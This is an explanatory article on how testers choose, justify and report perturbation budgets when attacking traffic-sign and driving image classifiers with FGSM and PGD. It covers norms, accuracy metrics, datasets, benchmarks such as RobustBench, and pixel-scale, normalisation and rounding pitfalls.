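# Choosing and Reporting Perturbation Budgets in Adversarial Tests of Vehicle Image Classifiers

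## What a perturbation budget is and how gradient-sign attacks use it

A traffic-sign classifier takes a small picture of a road sign and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 60". In an ordinary 8-bit colour image, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number, or level, from 0 to 255. If a tester shifts every value up or down by at most 8 levels, a driver would still see the same stop sign, perhaps with a faint grain over it. But the classifier may return a different label if the tester has chosen the direction of each shift to mislead it as much as possible. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the difference between it and the original a perturbation.

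The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change that the tester may make to an image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a general definition in which a changed version x′ of an original image x is a valid adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is some measure of distance, and the classifier gets x′ wrong. The definition assumes that changes this small do not alter the true label, so that a stop sign is still a stop sign. Because ε is a limit on D, its value is useless unless the distance measure is also given.

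### Measuring the size of a change

The usual measure of perturbation size for the attacks described here is the ℓ∞ norm (read "ell-infinity"), the size of the largest change to any single pixel value. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels, or 8/255 of the full range, the tester may shift one value by 8 or all of them by 8, and both perturbations have the same ℓ∞ size. The main alternative is the ℓ2 norm, or straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reports that most work uses one of these two norms, and its own experiments use ℓ2.

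The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Shifting all of them by 8 levels gives an ℓ∞ size of 8 and an ℓ2 size of 8 × √3,072, about 443. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives a size of 255 in both norms, so it is smaller than the uniform shift by ℓ2 but much larger by ℓ∞. The ℓ2 size of a uniform shift also grows with the number of pixels, which is why Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who compare images of different resolutions, convert it to a mean squared error by dividing ε² by the number of values.

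### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack that spends an ℓ∞ budget, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, which is high when the classifier gives little probability to the correct label y, and θ is the model's parameters. While training adjusts θ to lower the loss, the attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, has one entry for each pixel value, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network. The sign function then discards the size of each entry and keeps only its sign, as +1, −1 or 0.

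FGSM can ignore the sizes of the gradient's components because ℓ∞ lets each pixel value change by up to ε, however much the others change. If the loss were linear, the most damaging perturbation would change every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The same is true of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, so FGSM finds its exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a deep network the loss curves, so a single step is only an approximation and can miss errors that a search with more steps would find.

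The same linear reasoning explains how imperceptible shifts can change a label. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by ε·m·n. Doubling the number of inputs doubles that change, while the perturbation's ℓ∞ size stays at ε.

Three pixel values are enough to work the formula by hand. Let ε be 8 levels and the gradient entries, in loss per level, be as follows.

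| Original value | Gradient | Sign | After the step | After clipping | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.004 | +1 | 128 | 128 | +8 |
| 3 | −0.030 | −1 | −5 | 0 | −3 |
| 250 | +0.001 | +1 | 258 | 255 | +5 |

The third value has a far weaker gradient than the second, but the FGSM step is the full 8 levels for both. An image file can't hold the resulting values of −5 and 258, so the attack ends by clipping, which sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 255 to 255. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for financial images, describes the usual implementation as one step followed by a clip to the valid range. Clipping can only bring a value closer to its original, so the result stays within the budget, but it also weakens the attack. By the straight-line estimate, the unclipped step would raise the loss by 8 × (0.004 + 0.030 + 0.001) = 0.28,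 while the clipped step raises it by 8 × 0.004 + 3 × 0.030 + 5 × 0.001 = 0.127, less than half as much. The effect probably matters most for very dark or overexposed signs, where many values lie near the ends of the range.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient-sign step with a smaller stride. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

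xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which pulls the image back inside the budget after every step. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection is easy to carry out: any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from its original goes back to the nearest permitted value. The attack also clips to the valid range, as FGSM does.

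Mądry and colleagues trained their network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, against a 7-step attack with a step size of 2 levels and a budget of 8. The pixel value of 120 from the example can then range from 112 to 128. If it starts at 120 and the gradient stays positive, it goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. If changes elsewhere in the image then make the gradient negative, the value drops back to 126. FGSM cannot make that correction because it sets every direction from one gradient at the original image. Mądry and colleagues also start each run at a random point inside the budget, so a tester can repeat the attack from several starting points.

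The step size and number of steps determine whether PGD can use its full budget. Seven steps of 2 levels can move a pixel value by up to 14 levels, more than enough to reach the edge of an 8-level budget. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* uses ten steps of ε/10 from the unmodified image, so a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, used ten steps of 0.02 for every budget they tried. If the attack starts from the unmodified image, those steps can move a pixel value by at most 0.20, so raising the budget to 0.30 has no effect. Their classifier's accuracy was 4.21% at both 0.20 and 0.30, which is consistent with this limit, though accuracy was already so low that it had little further to fall.

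Both attacks need the gradient, which depends on the model's parameters, so they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and may have only the model's answers to a limited number of queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation because robustness to an attacker who knows everything implies robustness to one who knows less, but not vice versa. A manufacturer testing its own classifier already has full access, but one that buys its vision component as a sealed unit may have to ask the supplier to run the test.

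### The rates that come out of a test

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it still gets right under attack at a given budget. The misclassification rate is one minus robust accuracy, so it includes images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The attack success rate excludes those images and is the share of initially correctly classified images that the attack makes the classifier get wrong.

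Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack at ε = 8/255 causes it to misclassify 380 of those 950.

| Measure | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 950 of 1,000 | 95% |
| Robust accuracy | 570 of 1,000 | 57% |
| Misclassification rate | 430 of 1,000 | 43% |
| Attack success rate | 380 of 950 | 40% |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who attack only images that the model first classifies correctly, state that robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate, which here gives 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The attack success rate therefore equals the misclassification rate only for a model with perfect clean accuracy. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended models, gives this as a reason for reporting attack success. The choice of metric affects comparisons between models. A model with 99% clean accuracy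 and a 40% attack success rate has 59.4% robust accuracy, while one with 85% clean accuracy and a 30% attack success rate has 59.5%. Their robust accuracy is nearly the same, although the attack overturned a larger share of the first model's correct answers.

Papers define attack success rate differently. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines it over the whole test set, which gives 43% rather than 40% for the example above. Carlini and colleagues note that papers also differ on whether the original image must be classified correctly before its altered copy counts as an adversarial example. Readers cannot convert an attack success rate into another measure unless its denominator is stated.

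*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) defines an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Checking every perturbation is generally computationally infeasible, so an attack tries only some of them and may miss one that causes a misclassification. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the measured misclassification rate is a lower bound on the true rate.

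### Two road-sign datasets

Much of the evidence on vehicle classifiers comes from two public collections of sign images. One, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), contains 51,840 images in 43 classes. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues extracted them from about ten hours of daytime video they recorded on German roads in 2010 (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). Each physical sign contributes 30 images, taken as the car approached it. All 30 are in the same subset, so no sign in the 12,630-image test set also appears in training. Each image shows one sign with a narrow border around it, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which hosts the data. Classifiers do very well on unaltered images. In the 2011 competition, convolutional neural networks, which learn from the training images what features to look for, outperformed the human test subjects.

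The *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, from the University of California, San Diego, covers 47 types of American sign, with 7,855 annotations on 6,610 video frames. The frames come from several cameras, some colour and some greyscale, and the signs in them measure from 6 by 6 to 167 by 168 pixels. The classes are very uneven in size, and *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) explains that earlier studies have often kept only the 16 most frequent signs for this reason. Two papers that report results on LISA may therefore involve tasks of quite different difficulty. Tadessa and colleagues used all 47 types, and their network reached a clean accuracy of 84.93%, so it misclassified about 15% of signs before any attack.

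GTSRB supplies signs already cropped from the camera frame, while LISA supplies whole frames, the position of each sign, and tools for extracting the signs. A classification test on either dataset covers only the naming of signs that have already been found. Testers usually resize the crops to a common size; Tadessa and colleagues used 128 by 128 pixels. Attacks commonly run on the resized crop, in which case the budget limits changes to that crop, not to the frame the camera recorded.

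### What a single value of ε leaves open

The accuracy of Tadessa and colleagues' LISA classifier falls from 84.93% with no attack to 12.40% under PGD at ε = 0.05, the smallest nonzero budget they tried with that attack. A tester free to pick a smaller budget without giving a reason could report almost any accuracy between those figures, including one that makes the network look acceptable. Accuracy can also hold up as the budget grows and then drop suddenly. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits to withstand perturbations of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It kept 89.3% accuracy against their strongest attack at that budget, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets. Whether a report described this model as robust or fragile would therefore depend on whether the tested budgets stopped at 0.3 or started slightly higher.

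At the other extreme, a budget can be so large that a classifier's failure proves nothing. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker allowed to change every value by more than 0.5 on that scale can turn any picture into uniform grey, leaving no sign for a classifier to recognise.

Even at the same ε, results can differ widely between attacks, so a report needs to name the attack. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, tested the EfficientNetB0 network on GTSRB at ε = 0.03, and it scored 97.32% under FGSM and 55.47% under PGD. The size of the perturbation that ε represents also depends on the pixel scale. An ε of 0.03 is nearly 8 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but about 4 if the tester has rescaled them to run from −1 to 1.

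## Deciding what the test must show, and the budgets now in use

A tester can justify the perturbation budget ε for a vehicle classifier only by saying what the test should establish. Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for attacking a model: to see whether it would withstand someone who wants it to fail, to find its worst-case behaviour in an unpredictable environment, and to measure how far machine learning still falls short of human ability. They add that the reason for a study should shape its method.

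### How the purpose changes the budget

When the concern is an attacker, ε should reflect what that attacker can do. Carlini and colleagues list misread road signs among the possible attacks, but note that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. Researchers often justify a small ε by assuming that the attacker must escape human notice. That assumption makes sense for pictures on a website, which people will look at, but nobody normally watches the images that pass from a car's camera to its classifier. Someone who could alter those images would only have to get past the vehicle's automatic checks. If there were none, the attacker could replace the image of a stop sign with one of a different sign, and no small ε would describe the threat.

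Testing for failures caused by chance variation requires a different limit. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the difference, whereas an attack searches for the failure directly. If a powerful attack can't find one, they argue, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't cause one. This evidence covers only changes within the budget, so ε should be at least as large as the disturbances that the camera and its software produce.

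To compare a model with people, researchers can raise the budget for as long as people still recognise the sign, because a person would not make the errors the model makes up to that point. Carlini and colleagues report that attacks often reduce better-than-human accuracy to the level of random guessing. To track progress over several years, researchers need to keep the budget fixed, even if its value is somewhat arbitrary.

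Suppose that noise and compression in a camera shift pixel values by at most 3 levels, and that people still read the signs reliably after an attack of 30 levels. A test for chance variation then needs a budget of about 3/255, while a test comparing the classifier with people could use up to 30/255. A single test at 8/255 would be stricter than the first purpose requires and, for the second, would leave attacks between 8 and 30 levels untested. The budget for an attacker would have to be set separately, because it depends on the vehicle's own checks.

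### Stating the threat model

A threat model sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge and means. Carlini and colleagues call for one even in studies with no real attacker in mind, because without it a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, anyone could disprove the claim that a sign classifier is robust by painting over a sign. A testable claim would be that the classifier keeps 90% accuracy on a given test set under every ℓ∞ change of up to 4/255. A better attack at the same budget could refute that claim, whereas an attack at 16/255 could at most show that it has little practical value.

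An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if it must produce one particular wrong label. The misclassification rate usually comes from untargeted attacks, so it counts a 50 km/h limit read as 60 the same as a stop sign read as a speed limit. Carlini and colleagues observe that in malware detection, the only error that matters may be a malicious file passing as harmless. A vehicle tester could likewise report the confusions that would lead to dangerous driving separately.

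They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even when the attacker knows how it works. They allow the defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The weights of a network installed in thousands of cars are probably not easy to replace, since that means retraining the network and updating every car.

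The usual labels for an attacker's knowledge don't always match what the tester did. Khan, Chowdhury and Khan (2022), in *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers*, require a white-box attacker to know the defence as well as the model. Their defence combines two networks, random cropping, and a text reader that looks for words such as "STOP". But they computed the attacks against only one of the two networks, which is closer to what they call a gray-box attack, where the attacker knows the model but not the defence. The defended system's 87% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1 therefore doesn't show how it would perform against an attack on the whole system.

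*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses "gray-box" in another sense. Its attacker can compute gradients through the part of the driving network that processes images but has no access to the part that plans the route. A report should therefore list what the attacker could access, whichever label it uses.

### What an ℓ∞ budget assumes about a vehicle

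An ℓ∞ test is least realistic about what the attacker can do. It assumes that the attacker can change every pixel value separately, after the camera has captured the image and before the classifier receives it. In a real car, that would require access to the software or to the link between camera and computer. FGSM and PGD also compute a new perturbation for each image, which takes time. The more elaborate attack by Zeng and colleagues takes about 6.7 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card, which they acknowledge is too slow to alter every frame of a 30-frames-per-second video as it arrives.

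An attacker can avoid that delay by preparing one perturbation in advance. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) compute a single pattern for a whole driving video and add it to every frame. But they assume that the attacker can write to the image.

In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues contrast such digital attacks with physical ones, which reach the classifier through the scene or the camera. An attacker can mark the road or put a specially designed sticker on a stop sign. Bright light can briefly blind the camera, and a carefully aimed laser can change the apparent colour of a traffic light. Ultrasound can disturb the camera's stabiliser and blur the picture.

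They study electromagnetic signal injection, in which a transmitter near the car interferes with the camera's circuits. Earlier researchers showed that the transmitter can be as small as a credit card. The interference makes some of the data packets carrying the image's rows go missing. The software then assigns values to the wrong colours, which leaves coloured strips across the picture.

A strip of this kind can change some pixels far more than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. In the simulation by Liao and colleagues, some affected pixels receive a neighbour's green value in place of their own red one. If a pixel on a stop sign has a red value of 200 and a green value of 30, its red value would fall to about 30. This change of 170 levels is more than twenty times the budget, while rows outside the strip may not change at all. A sticker also makes large changes to a small area.

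### Why test with ℓ∞ changes anyway

Carlini and colleagues accept that limits based on ℓp norms, the family that includes ℓ∞ and ℓ2, are a poor match for real threats. They defend these limits partly because they are precise enough for researchers to measure robustness against. They also argue that a model which fails under small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. They report no experiment to support this judgement, and it does not follow logically, since a sticker is not a small ℓ∞ change. They presumably think that a classifier which breaks under barely visible changes relies on fragile features, which an attacker with cruder methods could also exploit.

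In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed digitally perturbed stop signs, photographed them, and found that many of the perturbations lost their effect at some distances. So an attack that works on a digital image may fail when printed. But an attacker can design a sticker to work physically from the start, as in several of the studies that Liao and colleagues cite. The experiment is therefore good evidence about printed copies of digital attacks, but much weaker evidence about whether a classifier is safe from attacks designed for physical use.

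The objection that real attackers don't use small pixel changes matters most when a classifier passes, because a pass at 8/255 leaves stickers, lasers and signal injection untested. A tester concerned with attackers therefore learns more from a failure. If the concern is chance variation, a pass is more informative, because it covers every kind of disturbance within the budget, as far as the attack was able to search. A failure is harder to interpret, because it may depend on a precise arrangement of changes across thousands of pixel values that random noise would be very unlikely to produce.

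### Budgets in driving studies

The table gives the budgets from four driving studies, converted where possible to levels on the 0–255 scale.

| Study | Year | System attacked | Stated budget | Levels out of 255 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 2017 | Stop-sign detector and sign classifier | 0.2 × 255 | 51 | Very large on purpose, to show that even a strong attack fails across distances |
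| Khan and colleagues | 2022 | Classifier for 18 types of American sign | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 | About 13, 26 and 51 | Earlier studies used 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | Networks that output steering and speed | 2 for simulated video, 5 for real video | 2 and 5 | People should not notice the change |
| Zeng and colleagues | 2026 | Networks that plan the car's path | 0.03, outside pixel space | No equivalent | A "balanced" point between attack success and image quality |

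The pixel budgets range from 2 to 51 levels, a factor of about 25. None of the reasons given for them refers to a particular vehicle's camera or to what a particular attacker could do.

Lu and colleagues' budget of 51 levels is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which puts it between the 0.1 and 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on that scale, although Lu and colleagues describe it as very large compared with those figures. It is still large for a photograph of a road sign. A large budget also suits their argument, because they wanted to show that attacks fail, and failure with a large budget is stronger evidence of that than failure with a small one.

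Khan and colleagues base their range of budgets on only two earlier papers, one of which is about text classification, where the inputs have no pixels. The budgets are high. At ε = 0.1, PGD cut their undefended network's accuracy from 98% to 8%. They report that at ε = 0.2, the older defences they compared with their own fell to nearly 0% accuracy under PGD. When several systems are all near zero, the test cannot distinguish between them. Smaller budgets would have shown more about where each began to fail.

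Zhang and colleagues chose 2 and 5 levels as a compromise between causing errors and keeping the images visually similar, and illustrate the choice with example pictures at several budgets. In simulation, a perturbation of at most 2 levels changed one network's steering output by 29.2° on average. Their systems produce numbers instead of class labels, so this result can't be converted to a misclassification rate. It does show that a budget well below 8/255 can cause large errors in a driving network.

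In the study by Zeng and colleagues, the 0.03 limit applies to changes in a compressed code of the image and in the process that turns the code back into an image, rather than to changes in pixel values. A small change to the code can shift some pixels a lot and others hardly at all, so the figure can't be converted to k/255. They found that larger budgets made the attack succeed more often but degraded the image. Beyond their default, attack success rose only slightly while image quality fell noticeably.

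That is a reasonable way to tune an attack, but a poor way to set a pass mark for a classifier. The balance depends on how easily the model fails, so a tester who repeated the procedure on two classifiers could get a different budget for each. The more fragile classifier might even get the easier test, because a smaller perturbation would defeat it.

A similar problem arises when a manufacturer borrows a budget from a paper about attacks. Researchers who want to show that an attack is powerful have good reason to keep ε small, since success with 2 levels is more impressive than success with 20. If a manufacturer tests its own classifier at 2 levels and reports that it passed, the same budget makes the test lenient. Before reusing a published budget, a tester should check whether a small value made the paper's claim harder or easier to support.

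Liao and colleagues do not use ε, but their choice of interference levels is better grounded because, unlike any of the pixel budgets in the table, each level can be traced to a physical cause. They define mild, moderate and severe interference as 1 to 6, 7 to 12 and 13 to 20 coloured strips, the ranges in 300 images that other researchers had produced with real signal-injection equipment. On daytime traffic scenes, one model's object-detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.783 without an attack to 0.680, 0.465 and 0.289 at the three levels.

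### How 8/255 became the convention

None of the four studies uses 8/255, the most familiar budget in general research on image classifiers. Mądry and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and other researchers then routinely tested new attacks on their published model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public benchmark that ranks models by robust accuracy, with a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 32-by-32-pixel images, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Croce and colleagues took these limits from earlier work, assuming that changes of this size should leave the true label intact. Whether people can still recognise images at 8/255 has to be tested, and a limit suited to ten broad categories may not suit 43 types of road sign.

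A shared budget is useful because it makes results easier to compare. When RobustBench was introduced, there were already more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and Croce and colleagues found it often unclear which defences improved robustness and which only made the usual attacks perform badly. RobustBench therefore tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and gives the attacker full access to the model. If two models face the same images, budget and attacks, a gap in their scores is much more likely to reflect a difference between the models.

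The benchmark excludes some kinds of defence, including any that behave randomly, to keep the comparison reliable. Khan and colleagues' system would not qualify because it crops each image at random positions.

RobustBench also ranks CIFAR-10 models under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This budget allows much smaller uniform changes, since shifting every pixel value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

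RobustBench's stated aim is to track real progress in adversarial robustness, and its website offers the leaderboard and a library of models. The best CIFAR-10 entry in the published description, from a March 2021 paper, had 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.56% robust accuracy at 8/255, so it failed on about a third of the images under attack. The leaderboard accepts new entries, so anyone who cites a top score should give the date.

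Testing at 8/255 has limited benefit for a vehicle classifier. RobustBench covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but no road-sign dataset, and a GTSRB score cannot be compared with a CIFAR-10 score at the same budget because the images and classes differ. The shared budget does help a tester compare sign classifiers if they were all tested on the same images with the same attacks. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to small ℓp changes necessary but not sufficient. RobustBench also has a separate leaderboard for common corruptions, which imitate natural changes to images. That leaderboard measures average accuracy without an attacker.

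### Is 8/255 unrealistically strong?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so much that a simple detector can catch nearly all of them. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with no protection against attacks, and AutoAttack fooled it on every image. They then added a detector that uses a Fourier transform to measure the strength of coarse and fine patterns in an image, and learns to tell attacked images from clean ones. To score the combination, they multiplied the attack's success rate by the share of attacked images that the detector missed.

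In one version of the experiment, the detector saw only the input images and used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It missed none of the AutoAttack images, so the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Two other attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, also fooled the undefended network every time, but the detector missed 53% and 43% of their images. Both search for a very small change that causes an error, whereas AutoAttack's main attacks maximise the loss within a fixed budget. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, 11% of AutoAttack images got through, compared with 4% at 64 by 64. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that results on small images may not carry over to practical systems that use higher resolutions.

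These results are a good reason not to treat 8/255 as a realistic attack on a monitored system. However, the attacks were not designed to avoid the detector. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for assuming that an attacker is unaware of the defence, and they expect a proper evaluation to attack the whole system, including the detector. An attacker who knew about the Fourier check could look for perturbations that fool both the classifier and the detector, and the experiment doesn't show how often that would succeed at 8/255.

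False alarms also matter in a car. The detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 96.31% for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Since it missed no attacks, about 7% of the images it flagged must have been clean. Almost every image on the road is clean, so false alarms could easily make up most of the warnings, and the vehicle would need a safe way to respond to them.

The objection also applies to only one of the purposes, which is testing against an attacker who must get past a detector. How easily a detector notices a change has little to do with whether camera noise could shift pixel values by 8 levels, or whether a person could still read the sign. A tester asking either question may still find 8/255 too large or too small, but would need evidence about the camera or about human readers to decide.

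## Stating the budget in units others can reproduce

A tester who reports a budget of ε = 0.1 must also state the pixel scale for readers to know how much the image can change. An 8-bit image file stores pixel values as whole levels from 0 to 255, and most classifiers rescale these before passing them to the network. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, enough to cover a road sign in obvious grain. On the original scale, it is a tenth of a level, too little to change an 8-bit image at all. Tadessa and colleagues' budgets for the LISA signs are ambiguous in this way.

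Even copies of the same network can use different scales. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) describes two versions of Inception-v3, a network for ImageNet photographs. One attack tool divides each pixel level by 255 and subtracts 0.5, so the values run from −0.5 to 0.5, while the Keras library scales them to run from −1 to 1. For two other families of networks, Keras only subtracts a mean, so the values still span 255 units. The table adds the unshifted scale from 0 to 1 and a common form of normalisation.

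| Value passed to the network for level i | ε equal to 8 levels | Levels in ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| i, or i − mean | 8 | 0.1 |
| i/255, or i/255 − 0.5 | 0.031 | 25.5 |
| 2i/255 − 1 | 0.063 | 12.75 |
| (i/255 − μ)/0.229 | 0.137 | 5.8 |

### Converting for normalised inputs

The last row of the table shows normalisation, in which the software first scales pixel values to run from 0 to 1, then subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ. Each colour channel has its own μ and σ, usually calculated from the training images. If the attack adds δ to a pixel value x, the normalised value changes by

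(x + δ − μ)/σ − (x − μ)/σ = δ/σ

The mean cancels, so the conversion for each channel is

ε_normalised = ε_pixel / σ

A budget of 8/255 is 0.031 on the 0–1 scale. Many networks trained on ImageNet use σ = 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for the red, green and blue channels, which makes the normalised budgets about 0.137, 0.140 and 0.139 respectively.

Testers also need to divide PGD's step size by σ and normalize the clipping limits. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* defines its budget on the raw pixels, divides both ε and the step size by σ, and clips to the range from (0 − μ)/σ to (1 − μ)/σ. For a red channel with μ = 0.485 and σ = 0.229, those limits are about −2.12 and 2.25. If a tester left them at 0 and 1, clipping would force every red value into the range from 124 to 182 levels, and a black pixel would change by 124 levels, far more than any commonly used budget allows.

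It is simpler to attack the image on the pixel scale and normalise it afterwards. Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial *Adversarial Example Generation* (2018) does this with a classifier for MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits. The code undoes the normalisation, applies FGSM, clips to the range from 0 to 1, and normalises the result again. It takes the gradient with respect to the normalised image. This is safe for FGSM, which uses only the gradient's signs, because dividing by a positive σ doesn't change them. An ℓ2 attack also uses the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, so different values of σ across the colour channels would alter its direction.

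### Three budgets in the original FGSM paper

Goodfellow and colleagues used three pixel scales in the paper that introduced FGSM.

| Images | ε | Pixel scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 0 to 1 | 99.9% error for a softmax classifier, a simple linear model |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | Preprocessed to a standard deviation of about 0.5 | 87.15% error for a convolutional network |
| ImageNet | 0.007 | The scale used by the GoogLeNet network | One misclassified example, with no error rate |

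Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 for MNIST, which is about 64 levels of an 8-bit image. Their ImageNet budget of 0.007 is only one level, because they chose it to match the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion. That suggests a scale about two units wide, on which one level would be 0.0078. A reader who assumed a scale from 0 to 1 would take 0.007 to be 1.8 levels. The nominal budgets differ by a factor of about 36, but the pixel changes differ by a factor of about 64.

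The CIFAR-10 budget is about a fifth of a standard deviation. To convert it to levels, a reader would need the preprocessing code, which the paper links to in a footnote. The budget is therefore not directly comparable with one on the 0–1 scale, such as the 0.2 that Lu and colleagues used for stop signs. The lower error rate on CIFAR-10 also does not show that its classifier was more robust than the one for MNIST, since the images, models and budgets all differed.

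### Rounding to whole levels

Attacks usually work with fractions of a level, but an 8-bit image can't store them. If an attack changes a pixel value from 120 to 120.4, saving the image rounds it back to 120. Any change of less than half a level disappears, so an image that fooled the network may no longer do so after saving.

Bu and colleagues ran 20 published attack tools and found that 14 had lower success rates after their images' pixel values were rounded to whole levels. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack's success rate dropped from 100% to 10% and DeepFool's from 100% to 23%. These attacks make such small changes that their images probably lie just beyond the point where the label changes, so rounding can push them back.

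Rounding hardly affects FGSM at a large budget. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, or 76.5 levels, its success rate fell only from 98.61% to 98.58%. When Bu and colleagues changed ε to 76/255, the drop disappeared. Carlini and Wagner had similarly observed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that rounding rarely matters for FGSM at ε = 0.1 but does matter for attacks that make much smaller changes. They round every image before counting it as a success.

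Rounding can also take an image over its budget. An ε of 0.03 on the 0–1 scale is 7.65 levels, so FGSM moves a value of 120 to 127.65, which rounds to 128, a change of 8 levels. Writing the budget as k/255 with a whole number k avoids this, because each pixel's limits are then whole levels and rounding to the nearest level can't cross them. RobustBench marks a leaderboard entry that used 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. Even that small difference could change the ranking, because the entry's robust accuracy is 59.64% and its neighbours' are 59.66% and 59.53%.

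### Resizing, cropping and compression

The same ε describes a different budget depending on whether it is measured before or after the vehicle's software resizes the cropped sign. Suppose the software halves a picture's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. Raising every pixel by 8 levels raises each average by 8, but raising two pixels in a block by 8 and lowering the other two by 8 leaves the average unchanged.

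Enlarging a small image of a sign gives the attack more freedom than the camera image would allow. A colour crop of 20 by 20 pixels has 1,200 values, and after enlargement to 128 by 128 it has 49,152. An attack on the enlarged image can set each of these values separately, so it can create patterns that no change to the original 1,200 could produce. To test changes to the camera image, a tester should apply the budget before resizing and compute the gradient through the resizing step.

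*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) shows how much preprocessing can matter in face recognition. The study tested perturbations meant to stop a recogniser from matching a photograph to its owner. An iterated version of FGSM succeeded on 54.8% of photographs when the software resized the whole picture. When the software instead located, aligned and cropped the face, as deployed systems do, success on the same files fell by 30.5 percentage points. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the change in pixel resampling, and computing the attack through the alignment step recovered most of the loss. Moving the sampling grid by half a pixel, with no change of scale or crop, could reduce success by up to 55.5 points.

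The effect can be smaller. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports an average accuracy on attacked images of 87.79% with each target model's usual resizing and cropping, and 86.16% without them. Both studies computed their attacks on one set of models and tested them on others, so neither measures the effect on a white-box attack against a sign classifier.

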